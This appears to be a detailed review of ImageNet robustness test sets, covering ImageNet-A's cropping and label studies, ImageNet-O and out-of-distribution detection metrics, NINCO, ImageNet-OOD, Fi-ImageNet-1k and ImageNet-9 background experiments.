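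The volunteers knew the labels, so their boxes gave away where the labeled object was. Li and colleagues also tried object detectors, which have to locate the object without that help. They trained a detector on ImageNet photographs that already had boxes, combined it with an EfficientNet-B7 trained with AdvProp, and took the class of the most confident detection as the answer. Accuracy rose from 44.7% to 54.0%. Part of the benefit of cropping therefore doesn't depend on a person locating the object, although the boxes in the detector's training data did provide extra information.

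### The effect of object size

Cropping a photograph removes the background, but it also makes the object larger, because networks resize every picture to a fixed size. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues first shrank each photograph to the usual 224 × 224 pixels and measured the object in it. An object 107 pixels wide, for example, went into the network as a crop of 112 × 112 pixels. This removed the background but kept the object about the same size. They then repeated the test with crops twice that size.

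The table shows the ResNet-50's accuracy. The first column compares the longer side of the object's bounding box with the side of the picture.

| Size of the object | Images | Accuracy at about the original size (%) | Accuracy at twice that size (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1/2 | 2,140 | 11.9 | 13.8 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 2,213 | 23.8 | 31.0 |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 2,034 | 19.7 | 37.6 |
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 868 | 7.6 | 27.5 |
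| 1/16 or less | 118 | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| All | 7,373 | 16.9 | 27.0 |

In 41% of the photographs, the object's longer side is at most a quarter of the picture's side, or 56 pixels at the usual size of 224 by 224.

Cropping at the original size raised accuracy from 0% to 16.9%, which Li and colleagues attribute mainly to removing the background. Enlarging every crop to the usual 224 pixels raised it further to 25.2%, which they attribute mainly to the increase in size. The first figure probably overstates the effect of the background. A new ResNet-50 gets about 2% without any cropping, and the network accepts only certain input sizes, so the researchers had to enlarge many crops somewhat even in the "original size" test. Size clearly matters for small objects. In the group from 1/16 to 1/8, doubling the size raised accuracy from 7.6% to 27.5%.

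The 2,140 largest objects span more than half of the picture, and the network gets almost nine out of ten of them wrong even with the background cropped away. Small size can't explain those errors, and the background can explain few of them. Possible causes include an unusual pose, something covering part of the object, or a wrong label.

Li and colleagues therefore made a smaller test set, ImageNet-A-Plus, to study how well classifiers recognise the objects themselves. They left out photographs in which the object was very small and those that ResNet-50 classified correctly after cropping. They then cropped the remaining 3,286 photographs so that the object filled about as much of the picture as is normal for its class in ImageNet. EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp classified 49.6% of them correctly.

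They also tested people, using a clearer procedure than the one behind the 90% estimate. Four adults studied 600 ImageNet training photographs and then classified 200 ordinary validation photographs. Two of them scored below 90% and dropped out. The other two classified 600 pictures from ImageNet-A-Plus and got 79.5% and 76.7% right. For 92% of the pictures, at least one of the two was right.

People therefore scored almost 30 points higher than the best network, so backgrounds alone don't explain the classifiers' weakness. But the pictures were harder for people too, and networks did worst on those that both people got wrong. The scores can't directly replace the 90% estimate for ImageNet-A, because ImageNet-A-Plus excludes the tiniest objects but also the pictures that became easy after cropping. They still suggest that 90% is optimistic for people who didn't help build the test set.

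### Searching for the best zoom

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, studied framing without hand-drawn boxes. They resized each picture to 36 sizes and cropped it at nine positions, which gave 324 versions. They counted a picture as recognisable with the right zoom if the network classified at least one version correctly. By this measure, ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A rose from 0.2% to 66.7%.

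That number needs a comparison with chance, because 324 attempts at a question with 200 possible answers will often succeed by luck. The probability of at least one correct answer from independent random guesses is

$$1 - \left(\frac{199}{200}\right)^{324} \approx 80\%$$

Taesiri and colleagues use a simpler baseline. They multiply the number of attempts by 1/200 and cap the result at 100%, a cap their baseline reaches. ResNet-50 scores below both baselines. Its attempts aren't independent, since different crops of the same picture can lead to the same mistake.

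With the 36 most useful crops, ResNet-50 recognised 55.7% of the pictures in at least one crop. Random guessing would score about 17% if the guesses were independent, or 18% by the paper's method. So the network can recognise the object in many ImageNet-A pictures if they are cropped well. The 55.7% is an upper limit, because the researchers picked the best crops after seeing the results, and in normal use there would be no way to tell which of the 36 answers was correct.

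Enlarging each picture and keeping only the centre gives the network a single attempt, which reduces the role of luck. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.1% to 14.6%. It also raised the accuracy of the vision Transformer ViT-B/32, which was not used to select the photographs, from 9.6% to 24.7%. It helped all the ImageNet-trained networks in the study, but not CLIP.

Zooming in on the centre works because ImageNet-A's objects tend to be in the middle of the picture. Taesiri and colleagues tested zooming in on nine positions and measured the share of pictures ResNet-50 could recognise from each position, using the best zoom level for each picture. On ImageNet-A, the centre beat the worst position by about 25 percentage points, while on ImageNet and ImageNet-R the difference was at most about 5. They warn that a model could improve on ImageNet-A just by learning to zoom in on the centre,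 without getting any better at recognising unusual objects.

The filter itself probably favours small objects. In Guo's rerun on ordinary validation images, the labelled object covered 44% of a typical picture before filtering, but only 21% among the correctly labelled pictures that survived. All these pictures came from ImageNet, so differences between ImageNet and websites such as Flickr can't explain the drop.

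### Wrong labels

A mislabeled photograph can easily pass the filter. If someone on Flickr tags a picture of a van as "ambulance", a network that doesn't classify it as an ambulance is right, but the filter counts its answer as a mistake and keeps the picture. Only the students, who select photographs by hand, can then remove it.

Guo measured the size of this effect, using earlier researchers' relabelling of the whole validation set to check which labels were wrong. In the 200 classes of ImageNet-A, 6.5% of labels were wrong before filtering, compared with 24.1% among the pictures that survived it. His rerun left out the selection by hand, so these figures show the share of wrong labels the students had to deal with, but are little help in estimating how many they missed.

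Li and colleagues' volunteers still rejected 127 of the 7,500 pictures (1.7%) because they contained several classes or were unrecognisable even to someone who knew the label. One picture labelled "ambulance" contained no ambulance, and one labelled "cucumber" showed eyeshades. But the volunteers' main job was drawing bounding boxes, so they may have missed subtler errors, such as a wrong species of insect.

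Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, arrived at a higher number without looking at the pictures one by one. They used two modern models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, whose mistakes tend to differ, and considered only pictures on which the two gave the same answer. On validation images of ImageNet-A's classes, this shared answer was wrong 2.57% of the time according to corrected labels. On ImageNet-A, the models agreed on 3,541 pictures, and their answer contradicted the label on 14.80% of them. The researchers blame the difference on wrong labels:

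$$(0.1480 - 0.0257) \times 3541 \approx 433$$

The estimated 433 wrong labels make up 5.8% of ImageNet-A. Volkov and colleagues call this a lower bound because it leaves out wrong labels on pictures where the models disagreed. But the estimate depends on the two models sharing mistakes no more often on ImageNet-A than on ordinary photographs, which seems doubtful for a collection of difficult pictures. The comparison is also uneven, because any listed object in a picture counts as correct under the corrected ImageNet labels, but only one does in ImageNet-A. If both models name the chair that a lynx is sitting on, their answer is counted as evidence of a wrong label. The true number could therefore be below 433.

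Guo had one volunteer, who saw no model's answers, check the labels of 200 random ImageNet-A pictures. The volunteer reached a decision on 140 of them and judged 14 of those labels (10%) to be wrong. The 95% confidence interval for this small sample runs from 5% to 16%, which includes the 6.5% rate for ordinary validation images of the same classes. So there's no clear evidence that ImageNet-A has more wrong labels than ImageNet, and the students probably removed most of the mislabeled pictures that the filter had let through.

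The volunteer found the other 60 pictures unclear, compared with only one of 30 ordinary validation pictures whose labels were already well established. If a person can't tell whether a given label is right for almost a third of ImageNet-A, it's hard to believe that people in general would choose the correct class for 90% of it. But this was a single volunteer, and some classes, such as "lycaenid" (a family of butterflies), require specialist knowledge.

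Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, also checked 600 randomly chosen pictures. Both rejected the label on 4.0% of them, but they agreed with the volunteer on only one of the 14 labels the volunteer had judged wrong. Guo trusts the volunteer more, partly because the volunteer didn't reject any of the 15 control labels known to be correct. But neither figure is very reliable, because the models and the volunteer agreed so little.

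The scores of strong classifiers put a rough limit on how many labels could be wrong. The best of Guo's 103 models matched the label on 91.5% of the same 600 pictures, which would be unlikely if far more than a tenth of the labels were wrong, unless the model had learned the wrong labels too. This is conceivable for models trained on web data, which, as Li and colleagues point out, may have a similar origin to ImageNet-A's pictures.

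Wrong labels would be a bigger problem in a harder ImageNet-A built with a better filter. Guo repeated the filtering with other networks in place of ResNet-50. With AlexNet, 14% of the surviving labels were wrong. With BEiTv2, one of the most accurate classifiers he tested, only 58 pictures survived, and 57% of those were mislabeled.

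## ImageNet-O: objects of classes the model was never taught

The 2,000 images in ImageNet-O, unlike those in ImageNet-A, are meant to show objects that belong to none of the classifier's classes. For example, ImageNet-1K has a class for triceratops but none for Tyrannosaurus rex, so any label a classifier gives to a picture of a T. rex is wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore ignore the label and look at the classifier's confidence, which should be low. If it is, a program that uses the classifier could pass the picture to a person instead of filing it under "triceratops". Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of using a score, such as confidence, to tell inputs of unknown classes from inputs of known classes.

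### Measuring a detector

The score should be higher for unknown objects. Hendrycks and colleagues use the negative of the maximum softmax probability as their anomaly score:

$$a(x) = -\max_i p_i(x)$$

The detector flags an image as unknown when $a(x)$ is above a threshold. With a threshold of −0.5, for example, it flags every image whose top class has a probability below 50%.

Precision is the share of flagged images that really are unknown. Recall is the share of unknown images that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold flags more images, which raises recall but usually reduces precision. AUPR is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so it covers all thresholds.

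Suppose two of 12 images are unknown, and we flag the images one at a time, starting with the one the classifier is least confident about. The unknown images come second and fifth.

| Images flagged | Unknown images among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 40% | 100% |

Recall rises twice, by half each time. A common way to compute the area is to multiply each rise by the precision at that point:

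$$\text{AUPR} = 0.5 \times 0.50 + 0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.45$$

Newer papers usually report two other metrics. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random unknown image has a higher anomaly score than a random known one. In the example, the first unknown image scores higher than nine of the ten known images and the second scores higher than seven, so AUROC is 16/20, or 80%. Random scores would give 50%.

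The other metric is the false positive rate at 95% recall, or FPR95. Confusingly, it treats the known images as the ones to find. The tester sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the known images, then measures the share of unknown images it also accepts. Lower is better. The example has only ten known images, so the detector can't accept exactly 95% of them. At 90%, it would reject the first two images and accept the rest, including one of the two unknown images, for a false positive rate of 50%.

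On ImageNet-O, a detector has to separate 2,000 unknown images from 10,000 known ones. If the anomaly scores were random, any group of flagged images would contain about the same mix as the whole collection, so precision would be the same at every level of recall:

$$\frac{2000}{2000 + 10000} \approx 16.67\%$$

This is therefore also the AUPR that a detector would get by chance. It depends on the mix. With all 50,000 validation images as the known set, chance would be 3.8%. The worst possible score isn't zero either. If all 10,000 known images had higher anomaly scores than any unknown one, AUPR would still be

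$$\frac{1}{2000}\sum_{k=1}^{2000}\frac{k}{10000+k} \approx 8.8\%$$

### Where the images come from

Earlier researchers had tested ImageNet detectors on close-ups of textures, photographs of scenes and computer-generated blobs. Some of these collections differ from ImageNet even in small patches, so a detector can tell them from ImageNet without recognising any object. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted unknown objects in pictures that otherwise resembled ImageNet's.

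The images in ImageNet-O come from the full ImageNet, known as ImageNet-21K or ImageNet-22K because it has almost 22,000 classes, with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K removed. The same people collected both datasets in the same way, so a T. rex from the full collection and a triceratops from ImageNet-1K should differ mainly in the animal, not in how someone found or chose the picture.

The researchers then ran a ResNet-50 on the remaining images and kept those it assigned to an ImageNet-1K class with high confidence. This is adversarial filtration again, except that the network's mistake is now being highly confident when no class is right. Graduate students selected clear images from these. The final classes include "verdigris", the green layer that forms on copper, and "photosphere", the visible surface of the sun.

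Because the images come from the full ImageNet, a model trained on that collection may have seen them with their correct labels. Its score then no longer measures how it handles classes it was never taught. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the test becomes trivial for such a model, and advise training only on ImageNet-1K. "Trivial" seems too strong, since a ResNet-50 that they pretrained on the full collection still reached only 21.9%.

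### Scores near chance

A ResNet-50 not used in the filtering scored 16.2%, slightly below the chance level of 16.67%, and a ResNet-152 scored 18.0%. The best of more than 20 networks was DeiT-base, a vision Transformer trained only on ImageNet-1K, with 24.8%. Averaged over all levels of recall, about a quarter of the images it flagged as unknown really were, compared with a sixth by chance.

A score below chance means that the classifier tends to be more confident about unknown objects than about known ones. This would be strange in a random collection of unknown objects, but the filter removed the ones that made the ResNet-50 unsure. Imagine that it kept only unknown images with a confidence above 90%, and that 7,000 of the 10,000 known images were also above 90%. The other 3,000 known images would all have higher anomaly scores than any unknown image, so the detector would flag them first.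 Even if the remaining 9,000 images came in random order, AUPR would be

$$\int_0^1 \frac{2000r}{3000 + 9000r}\,dr \approx 12\%$$

where $r$ is recall. For the network that did the filtering, a score below chance is therefore a result of the selection. The new ResNet-50 is more informative, because nobody chose the images by its answers. It still did no better than chance, so the overconfidence carried over from one network to another.

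The selection probably puts detectors based on softmax confidence at a disadvantage, because Hendrycks and colleagues looked for images on which this score fails and didn't do the same for any other score. If another detector beats softmax confidence on ImageNet-O with a ResNet-50, part of the difference may come from how they chose the images.

"Natural Adversarial Examples" reports three alternatives, none of which helped much. One of them, MaxLogit, skips the softmax and uses the largest raw score. This can help when a classifier gives high scores to several similar classes, such as dog breeds, because softmax would split the probability between them and make a familiar dog look unknown. With MaxLogit, DenseNet-121 fell from 16.1% to 15.8%, while a large ResNeXt-101 rose from 20.5% to 20.6%. Across more than ten networks, MaxLogit was slightly worse.

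The second alternative adds a branch to the network and trains it to output a separate estimate of confidence. This scored 14.3%, about two points below the ordinary ResNet-50. But the modified network also got only 0.35% on ImageNet-A, compared with 2.17% for the ordinary one, so it may have been a weaker network overall.

The third trains the network to predict how far an image has been rotated, on the idea that its predictions will be less accurate for unfamiliar objects. It scored 16.2%, the same as the plain ResNet-50. The paper's results for the two networks match to two decimal places on both ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A. This would be very unlikely if the networks were trained separately, so the result is hard to rely on.

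These experiments don't show whether softmax confidence was at a disadvantage, because MaxLogit uses nearly the same information. Images chosen because one method fails on them will tend to make the other fail too.

Hendrycks and colleagues left out two well-known methods. Outlier Exposure trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of extra images, but its inventors hadn't gotten it to work on ImageNet-1K at the usual image size. ODIN needs tuning on unknown images, which many researchers consider unfair because those images wouldn't be available in advance in real use.

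### Known objects among the unknown

The filter can also keep images that the classifier labels reasonably. "Pickle" is a class in the full ImageNet but not in ImageNet-1K, which does have "cucumber". If a ResNet-50 confidently labels a pickle as a cucumber, the filter keeps the picture, even though it would be hard to call this a mistake. The filter similarly kept mislabelled photographs for ImageNet-A.

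*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) measured how common such pictures are. It checked 400 random images from each of a dozen test sets for any object from ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes, including objects in the background, and left unclear cases out of the count. In ImageNet-O, 20.2% of the sampled images contained a known object, which means roughly 320 to 480 of the full 2,000, allowing for the sample size.

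Some of these images come from classes that overlap in meaning. Besides pickles, Bitterwolf and colleagues found "analytical balance", which is a kind of "scale". In other images, the main object is unknown to the model but a familiar one is also present, such as a plate next to a table knife.

Four other test sets that use images from the full ImageNet, without adversarial filtration, were worse, with known objects in 32% to 53% of their images. The filter tends to keep images with known objects, so the students who made the final selection for ImageNet-O must have removed many of them.

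How much a known object in an ImageNet-O image matters depends on which classes the test counts as known. The original test counts only 200, including "cucumber" and "scale", so pickles and analytical balances are a real problem. The "pastry dough" that Yang and colleagues found in ImageNet-O does less harm there because "dough" isn't one of the 200. Most researchers now use all 1,000 classes, so all of these objects count as known.

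Objects from known classes can also make a better classifier score worse. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a picture of a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. A vision Transformer recognised the oranges confidently enough for the detector to accept the image. A ResNet-50 labelled the picture "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so the detector rejected it. The scoring counts the Transformer's result as an error and the ResNet-50's as a success.

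*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) can be used to estimate the effect on ImageNet-O. The study tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large vision Transformer and the most accurate classifier in the study. The best detector accepted 18.0% of all ImageNet-O images at the FPR95 threshold, but only 12.3% of the 309 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues had judged clean. If those 309 are typical of the clean images in ImageNet-O, the detector accepted about 40% of the images with known objects, and those accepted images made up nearly half of its apparent errors.

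FPR95 on the full set should not fall below about 19%, because some of the images contain known objects. A detector that rejected all the other images, and treated these like any other known images, would still accept 95% of them, which produces that rate. EVA02-L is already below 19% because the detector rejects many images that contain known objects. A further fall could mean better detection, or it could mean that the model misses more of the known objects.

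### Two cleaner test sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a test set that is both clean and difficult requires checking every image. They did so for NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They displayed a vision Transformer's top five predictions beside each image to help them remember the 1,000 known classes. They removed an image if any object from a known class was even partly visible, or if they couldn't decide.

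NINCO is also strict about class names. The ImageNet-1K class "orangutan" gives the scientific name of the Bornean species, but its other names fit any orangutan, so NINCO excludes the Sumatran species as well. All but one of its 64 classes come from outside ImageNet, more than half of them from iNaturalist. NINCO therefore gives up some of ImageNet-O's similarity in style to ImageNet-1K in order to get cleaner images.

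With ImageNet-OOD, Yang and colleagues tried to keep that similarity. It has 31,807 images in 637 classes, all from the full ImageNet. They first removed every class above or below an ImageNet-1K class in WordNet, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. WordNet misses some overlaps, for example by not filing "cattle" under "herbivore", so they also left out all living things. They also removed unknown classes that a classifier could reasonably treat as unusual members of a known group. Then they spent 20 hours choosing classes by eye, which eliminated cases such as "viola", which is almost impossible to tell from "violin" in a photograph. They spent another six hours checking for mislabelled images.

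In NINCO's tests, the best combination, a vision Transformer with a detector based on its internal features, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it often confused with sea lions. Most people would also have trouble telling the two apart. But the combination also accepted 84% of the doughnuts, apparently as bagels, and 73% of the chicken quesadillas as burritos. The seal pictures do contain enough information to identify the animals, since a similar Transformer trained on the full ImageNet labelled 92% of them "fur seal".

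### Do newer detectors beat softmax confidence?

Many newer detectors use the network's features, the list of internal values from which it computes its class scores. The Mahalanobis detector records the average features $\mu_k$ of the training images in each class $k$, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features vary within classes. For a new image with features $\phi(x)$, the anomaly score is the distance to the nearest class average:

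$$a(x) = \min_k\, (\phi(x) - \mu_k)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_k)$$

The relative version subtracts the distance to the average of all training images, so features common to every class count for less. A simpler method takes the cosine of the angle between the image's features and each class average, which compares only their directions, and then applies softmax.

The table gives FPR95 on NINCO, averaged over its 64 classes. Unlike the ResNet-50, the vision Transformer was trained on the full ImageNet before ImageNet-1K.

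| Detector | Vision Transformer (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 51.9 | 72.4 |
| MaxLogit | 37.8 | 74.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 27.5 | 85.9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 31.2 | 69.5 |
| Cosine with softmax | 45.0 | 62.1 |

The Mahalanobis detector nearly halves the error rate of the Transformer but makes the ResNet-50 considerably worse, so the best detector depends on the network.

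Feature-based detectors also failed some tests that look easy. Bitterwolf and colleagues made simple artificial images, including plain black, white and grey ones, such as a broken camera might produce. With a ConvNeXt-B, a modern CNN, trained only on ImageNet-1K, the Mahalanobis detector accepted all of the plain images as known objects, while a detector using softmax confidence rejected them all.

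Yang and colleagues are more sceptical about newer detectors. They tested nine detectors on 13 CNNs trained only on ImageNet-1K. With unknown images from OpenImage-O, which has a different source from ImageNet, the ASH-B detector raised average AUROC from 84.6% to 90.1%. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B scored 79.5%, slightly below softmax confidence at 79.8%, and the best of the nine reached only 80.7%.

This seems to contradict the NINCO results because the two studies used different networks. For the ResNet-50 in the table, most of the newer methods have little effect or make results worse, much as Yang and colleagues found. The large improvements come from networks trained on more data, which Yang and colleagues didn't test.

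### An unknown object or an unfamiliar picture?

Yang and colleagues suspect that part of the progress on older test sets came from detecting differences in style. They counted the drawings and toys in ImageNet-R as known, because the network had been taught their classes, and the ordinary photographs in ImageNet-OOD as unknown. All nine detectors scored below chance (50% AUROC), which means they were more likely to flag a drawing or toy of a known class than a photograph of an unknown one. Softmax confidence came closest to chance, at 48.0%, while MaxLogit scored 40.4%.

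They also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The ResNet-50 still recognised the ostrich, and its confidence fell only from almost 100% to 98%. Three newer detectors had rated the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD, but two of them rated the zoomed version as more familiar than only about 61%. This is a single picture, but the drop is large given that the object and the prediction stayed the same.

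Another experiment tested detectors on five ResNet-50s with random parameters and no training. These networks hadn't learned any classes, so the detectors should have scored about 50%, and on ImageNet-OOD they roughly did. But they still tended to flag blurred photographs as unknown and to accept noisy ones and ImageNet-R's renditions as known, so they must have been responding to the look of the images. This is a good reason to draw unknown objects from the same source as the known ones, as Hendrycks and colleagues did.

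Researchers disagree about whether a detector *should* accept the cartoon lighthouse. If its job is to find new classes to add to a system, it should, because lighthouse is already a class, but if its job is to prevent errors, it should accept the cartoon only when the classifier labels it correctly. Yang and colleagues also tested this second task, counting every misclassified image as one to reject, and softmax confidence beat all eight other detectors. On ordinary ImageNet photographs mixed with ImageNet-OOD, it scored 86.9%, compared with 84.1% for MaxLogit.

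MaxLogit was slightly ahead when the task was to find new classes, even though the unknown images were the same. The two methods were almost identical on those images. Yang and colleagues traced the difference to known photographs that the network misclassifies, many of which get lower anomaly scores from MaxLogit. These lower scores help when the detector should accept every known object, but hurt when it should catch mistakes.

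*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) goes further and uses ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A as unknown data in one experiment, so a detector scores higher for rejecting any rendition, even one the model classifies correctly. The models tested are versions of CLIP, which recognises many renditions. Rejecting those would discard correct answers, so the experiment measures sensitivity to unusual pictures more than protection against errors.

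### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Liang and colleagues also use ImageNet-O for its original purpose. Their detector, LogitGap, subtracts the average of the other high scores from the top score. The basic form uses the top fifth of the classes, which leaves out the many classes unrelated to the picture. A second form uses a small sample of images of known classes to set the number of classes.

They tested a CLIP model with no ImageNet training, using all 1,000 classes. Softmax confidence gave an FPR95 of 75.9% and an AUROC of 79.5% on ImageNet-O. The second form of LogitGap improved these to 72.0% and 81.5%. The paper also proves that LogitGap's false positive rate is no higher than that of softmax confidence, but the proof requires the temperature, a number that divides every score before the softmax, to be above $2(K-1)$ for $K$ classes. That threshold is 1,998 for 1,000 classes, and an ordinary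 softmax uses a temperature of 1, so the proof does not apply there and the evidence for LogitGap is experimental.

Liang and colleagues report an AUPR of about 99% on ImageNet-O, which looks astonishing next to ResNet-50's 16.2%. But they appear to count the known images as the ones to find. With 50,000 known images and 2,000 unknown ones, chance would then be

$$\frac{50000}{50000 + 2000} \approx 96\%$$

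and 99% is a modest result. AUPR figures for ImageNet-O are comparable only when the papers agree on which images count as positive and on how many known images they use.

Rozumnyi and colleagues give the most recent results. The table shows FPR95 for four of their networks. DINOv3-7B learned from unlabelled images, and the researchers trained only a final layer on ImageNet-1K.

| FPR95 (%), best of 21 detectors | ImageNet-O | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
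|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.2 | 59.4 | 64.1 | 80.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 32.8 | 26.3 | 35.5 | 69.2 |
| DINOv3-7B | 30.6 | 18.1 | 38.4 | 64.4 |
| EVA02-L | 18.0 | 16.9 | 18.8 | 65.0 |

On ImageNet-O, the best AUROC was 79.5% for the ResNet-50 and 95.8% for EVA02-L. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best detector for each entry after seeing the results, which nobody could do in practice. ConvNeXt-B and EVA02-L were also trained on the full ImageNet, the source of ImageNet-O, against the advice of Hendrycks and colleagues.

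The table also helps show how much ImageNet-O's difficulty depends on the network used to select its images. ImageNet-OOD is a good comparison because its images come from the same source but were not selected this way. The ResNet-50 does five points worse on ImageNet-O than on ImageNet-OOD, while six of the seven other networks in the study do better on ImageNet-O. This fits the idea that ImageNet-O's images are especially hard for a ResNet-50, though the two sets also differ in their classes and in how many known objects they contain.

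The CLIP results also do not suggest that ImageNet-O is unfair to softmax confidence in general. In Liang and colleagues' tests, softmax confidence did slightly better than MaxLogit on ImageNet-O (75.9% against 77.2%, where lower is better) but five points worse on ImageNet-OOD. If the way ImageNet-O's images were selected had put softmax confidence at a disadvantage for CLIP too, we would expect the opposite.

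Models such as CLIP compare images with words, which allows a different approach. NegLabel gives the model a list of names for things outside the known classes and flags an image if it matches those names better than the known ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried this on eight such models. Softmax confidence gave an average FPR95 of 60.8% on ImageNet-O. A list that combined words from WordNet with suggestions from GPT-5.4, a large language model, lowered it to 47.6%, and a list of ImageNet-O's own class names lowered it to 19.0%. No real detector could have that last list, but the result suggests that the models can distinguish most of these objects when given the right names to compare them with.

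Fi-ImageNet-1k, the last column of the table, is Rozumnyi and colleagues' own test set. Its images come from the standard validation set of 50,000. When Volkov and colleagues relabelled that set, they could not assign 2,597 images to any class. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined these using reverse image search and descriptions from GPT-5.4. They accepted an image as unknown only if they could name the object and if two annotators, or three after a dispute, agreed. They found that 655 images showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small striped fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". Another 962 contained an object from one of those classes, and 980 remained unclear.

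No combination of model and detector got an FPR95 below 51% on these 655 images. They are difficult partly because an annotator had mistaken each of them for a known class, and more than half show a close relative of the labelled class. The training set probably contains similar mistakes, so a classifier may have learned to put some of these objects in the wrong class. Supplying the correct names, 522 in all, helped here too, and the best model's FPR95 fell to 6.0%.

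These images also affect ImageNet-O because its known images come from the same validation set. If the 655 are spread evenly over the classes, about 130 of the 10,000 "known" images show unknown objects, and correctly flagging one of them lowers a detector's precision.

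## ImageNet-9: separating the object from its background

Cropping ImageNet-A's photographs often changed the object's size as well as removing its surroundings. Xiao and colleagues built ImageNet-9 by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and changing their backgrounds. They could then compare a classifier's answers for the same object on different backgrounds.

### Nine broad classes

Software needs an object's approximate location to cut it out of a photograph. Some ImageNet photographs already had hand-drawn bounding boxes around their objects, but there were too few of these photographs to fill the original classes, so the researchers merged 370 classes into nine broad ones: dog (116 of the original classes), bird (52), vehicle (42), reptile (36), carnivore (35), insect (27), instrument (26), primate (20) and fish (16). The carnivore class presumably covers carnivores other than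 dogs, such as cats and bears.

Each broad class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. The researchers used only photographs with exactly one bounding box and discarded those that the cutting software couldn't handle. They also checked the test images by hand and removed bad cut-outs and backgrounds that still showed a second animal. This selection probably made the test easier, because a single object that stands out from its surroundings is easier to cut out and to recognise than a green insect on a green leaf.

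IN-9L, a training set drawn from the same 370 classes, has about four times as many images as ImageNet-9 because it includes photographs without bounding boxes.

### One insect in eight versions

Five of the seven edited versions depend on GrabCut, a program that separates an object from its background. GrabCut treats everything outside the bounding box as background. It then estimates which colours are typical of the object and which of the background, and repeatedly redraws the object's outline.

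Imagine a photograph of a beetle on a leaf. The label stays "insect" in all eight versions.

| Version | What happens to the photograph |
|---|---|
| Original | Nothing |
| Only-BG-B | A black rectangle covers the beetle's bounding box |
| Only-BG-T | Copies of a strip of the leaf cover the box |
| No-FG | Black fills the beetle's outline, leaving a silhouette |
| Only-FG | The beetle stays and everything else turns black |
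| Mixed-Same | The beetle appears on the background of another insect photograph |
| Mixed-Rand | The beetle appears on a background from a random class |
| Mixed-Next | The beetle appears on a background from the next class in the list, which is "instrument" |

For Only-BG-T, the researchers filled the object's box by repeating the largest strip of background outside it. A neural network could also have filled the gap, but one that had often seen insects on flowers might have added a new insect. The three mixed versions take their backgrounds from these filled-in pictures, so the object originally in each background is gone.

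The paper illustrates the versions with one insect photograph and a ResNet-50's predictions. The network predicted "insect" for the original, for the background without the insect, and for the insect on backgrounds from its own class and from a random class. It misclassified the insect on a plain black background and on a background from the next class.

### The BG-gap

The main measure of how much a network depends on backgrounds is

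$$\text{BG-gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}$$

Subtracting accuracy on Mixed-Rand from accuracy on Mixed-Same removes most of the effect of cutting out the objects, which a comparison with the original photographs would not do. GrabCut leaves rough edges and sometimes a thin rim of the old background, and these flaws, rather than the new scene, might make a network fail. Mixed-Same pictures have the same flaws, but their backgrounds come from the right class.

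The table compares two networks, each trained either on ImageNet or on the nine classes of IN-9L. The Wide ResNet has more filters in each layer than an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Wide ResNet, ImageNet | ResNet-50, nine classes | Wide ResNet, nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 97.2 |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3 | 81.7 | 89.9 | 90.6 |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3 | 73.0 | 75.6 | 78.0 |
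| BG-gap (points) | 6.0 | 8.7 | 14.3 | 12.6 |
| Only-BG-T | 17.8 | 20.7 | 43.6 | 45.1 |

The choice of control greatly affects how the two ResNet-50s compare. Both lose about 20 points between the original photographs and Mixed-Rand, but the one trained on ImageNet loses 14 of those points on Mixed-Same, compared with 6 for the one trained on nine classes. Using the original photographs as the control would therefore make the two models look equally dependent on backgrounds.

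Xiao and colleagues tested five networks trained on ImageNet and five trained on the nine classes. The BG-gap was between 6 and 14 points for the first group and between 13 and 22 for the second. It tended to be smaller for more accurate networks.

These gaps probably slightly understate the effect of a wrong background. If Mixed-Rand draws each of the nine classes equally often, one background in nine comes from the object's own class by chance. Excluding those images would multiply the gap by 9/8, from 14.3 to about 16.1 points for the ResNet-50 trained on nine classes. A rim of water around a fish could also narrow the gap by helping the network on Mixed-Rand, where the rest of the background gives no clue to the object's class.

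### Learning from backgrounds alone

Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on pictures without the object, to measure how much information backgrounds contain. These networks classified 42% to 49% of the original photographs correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing. On new pictures of the kind each was trained on, they scored 50% for Only-BG-T, 54% for Only-BG-B and 71% for No-FG. The No-FG score is so high because those pictures still show the object's outline, so it isn't really a test of the background.

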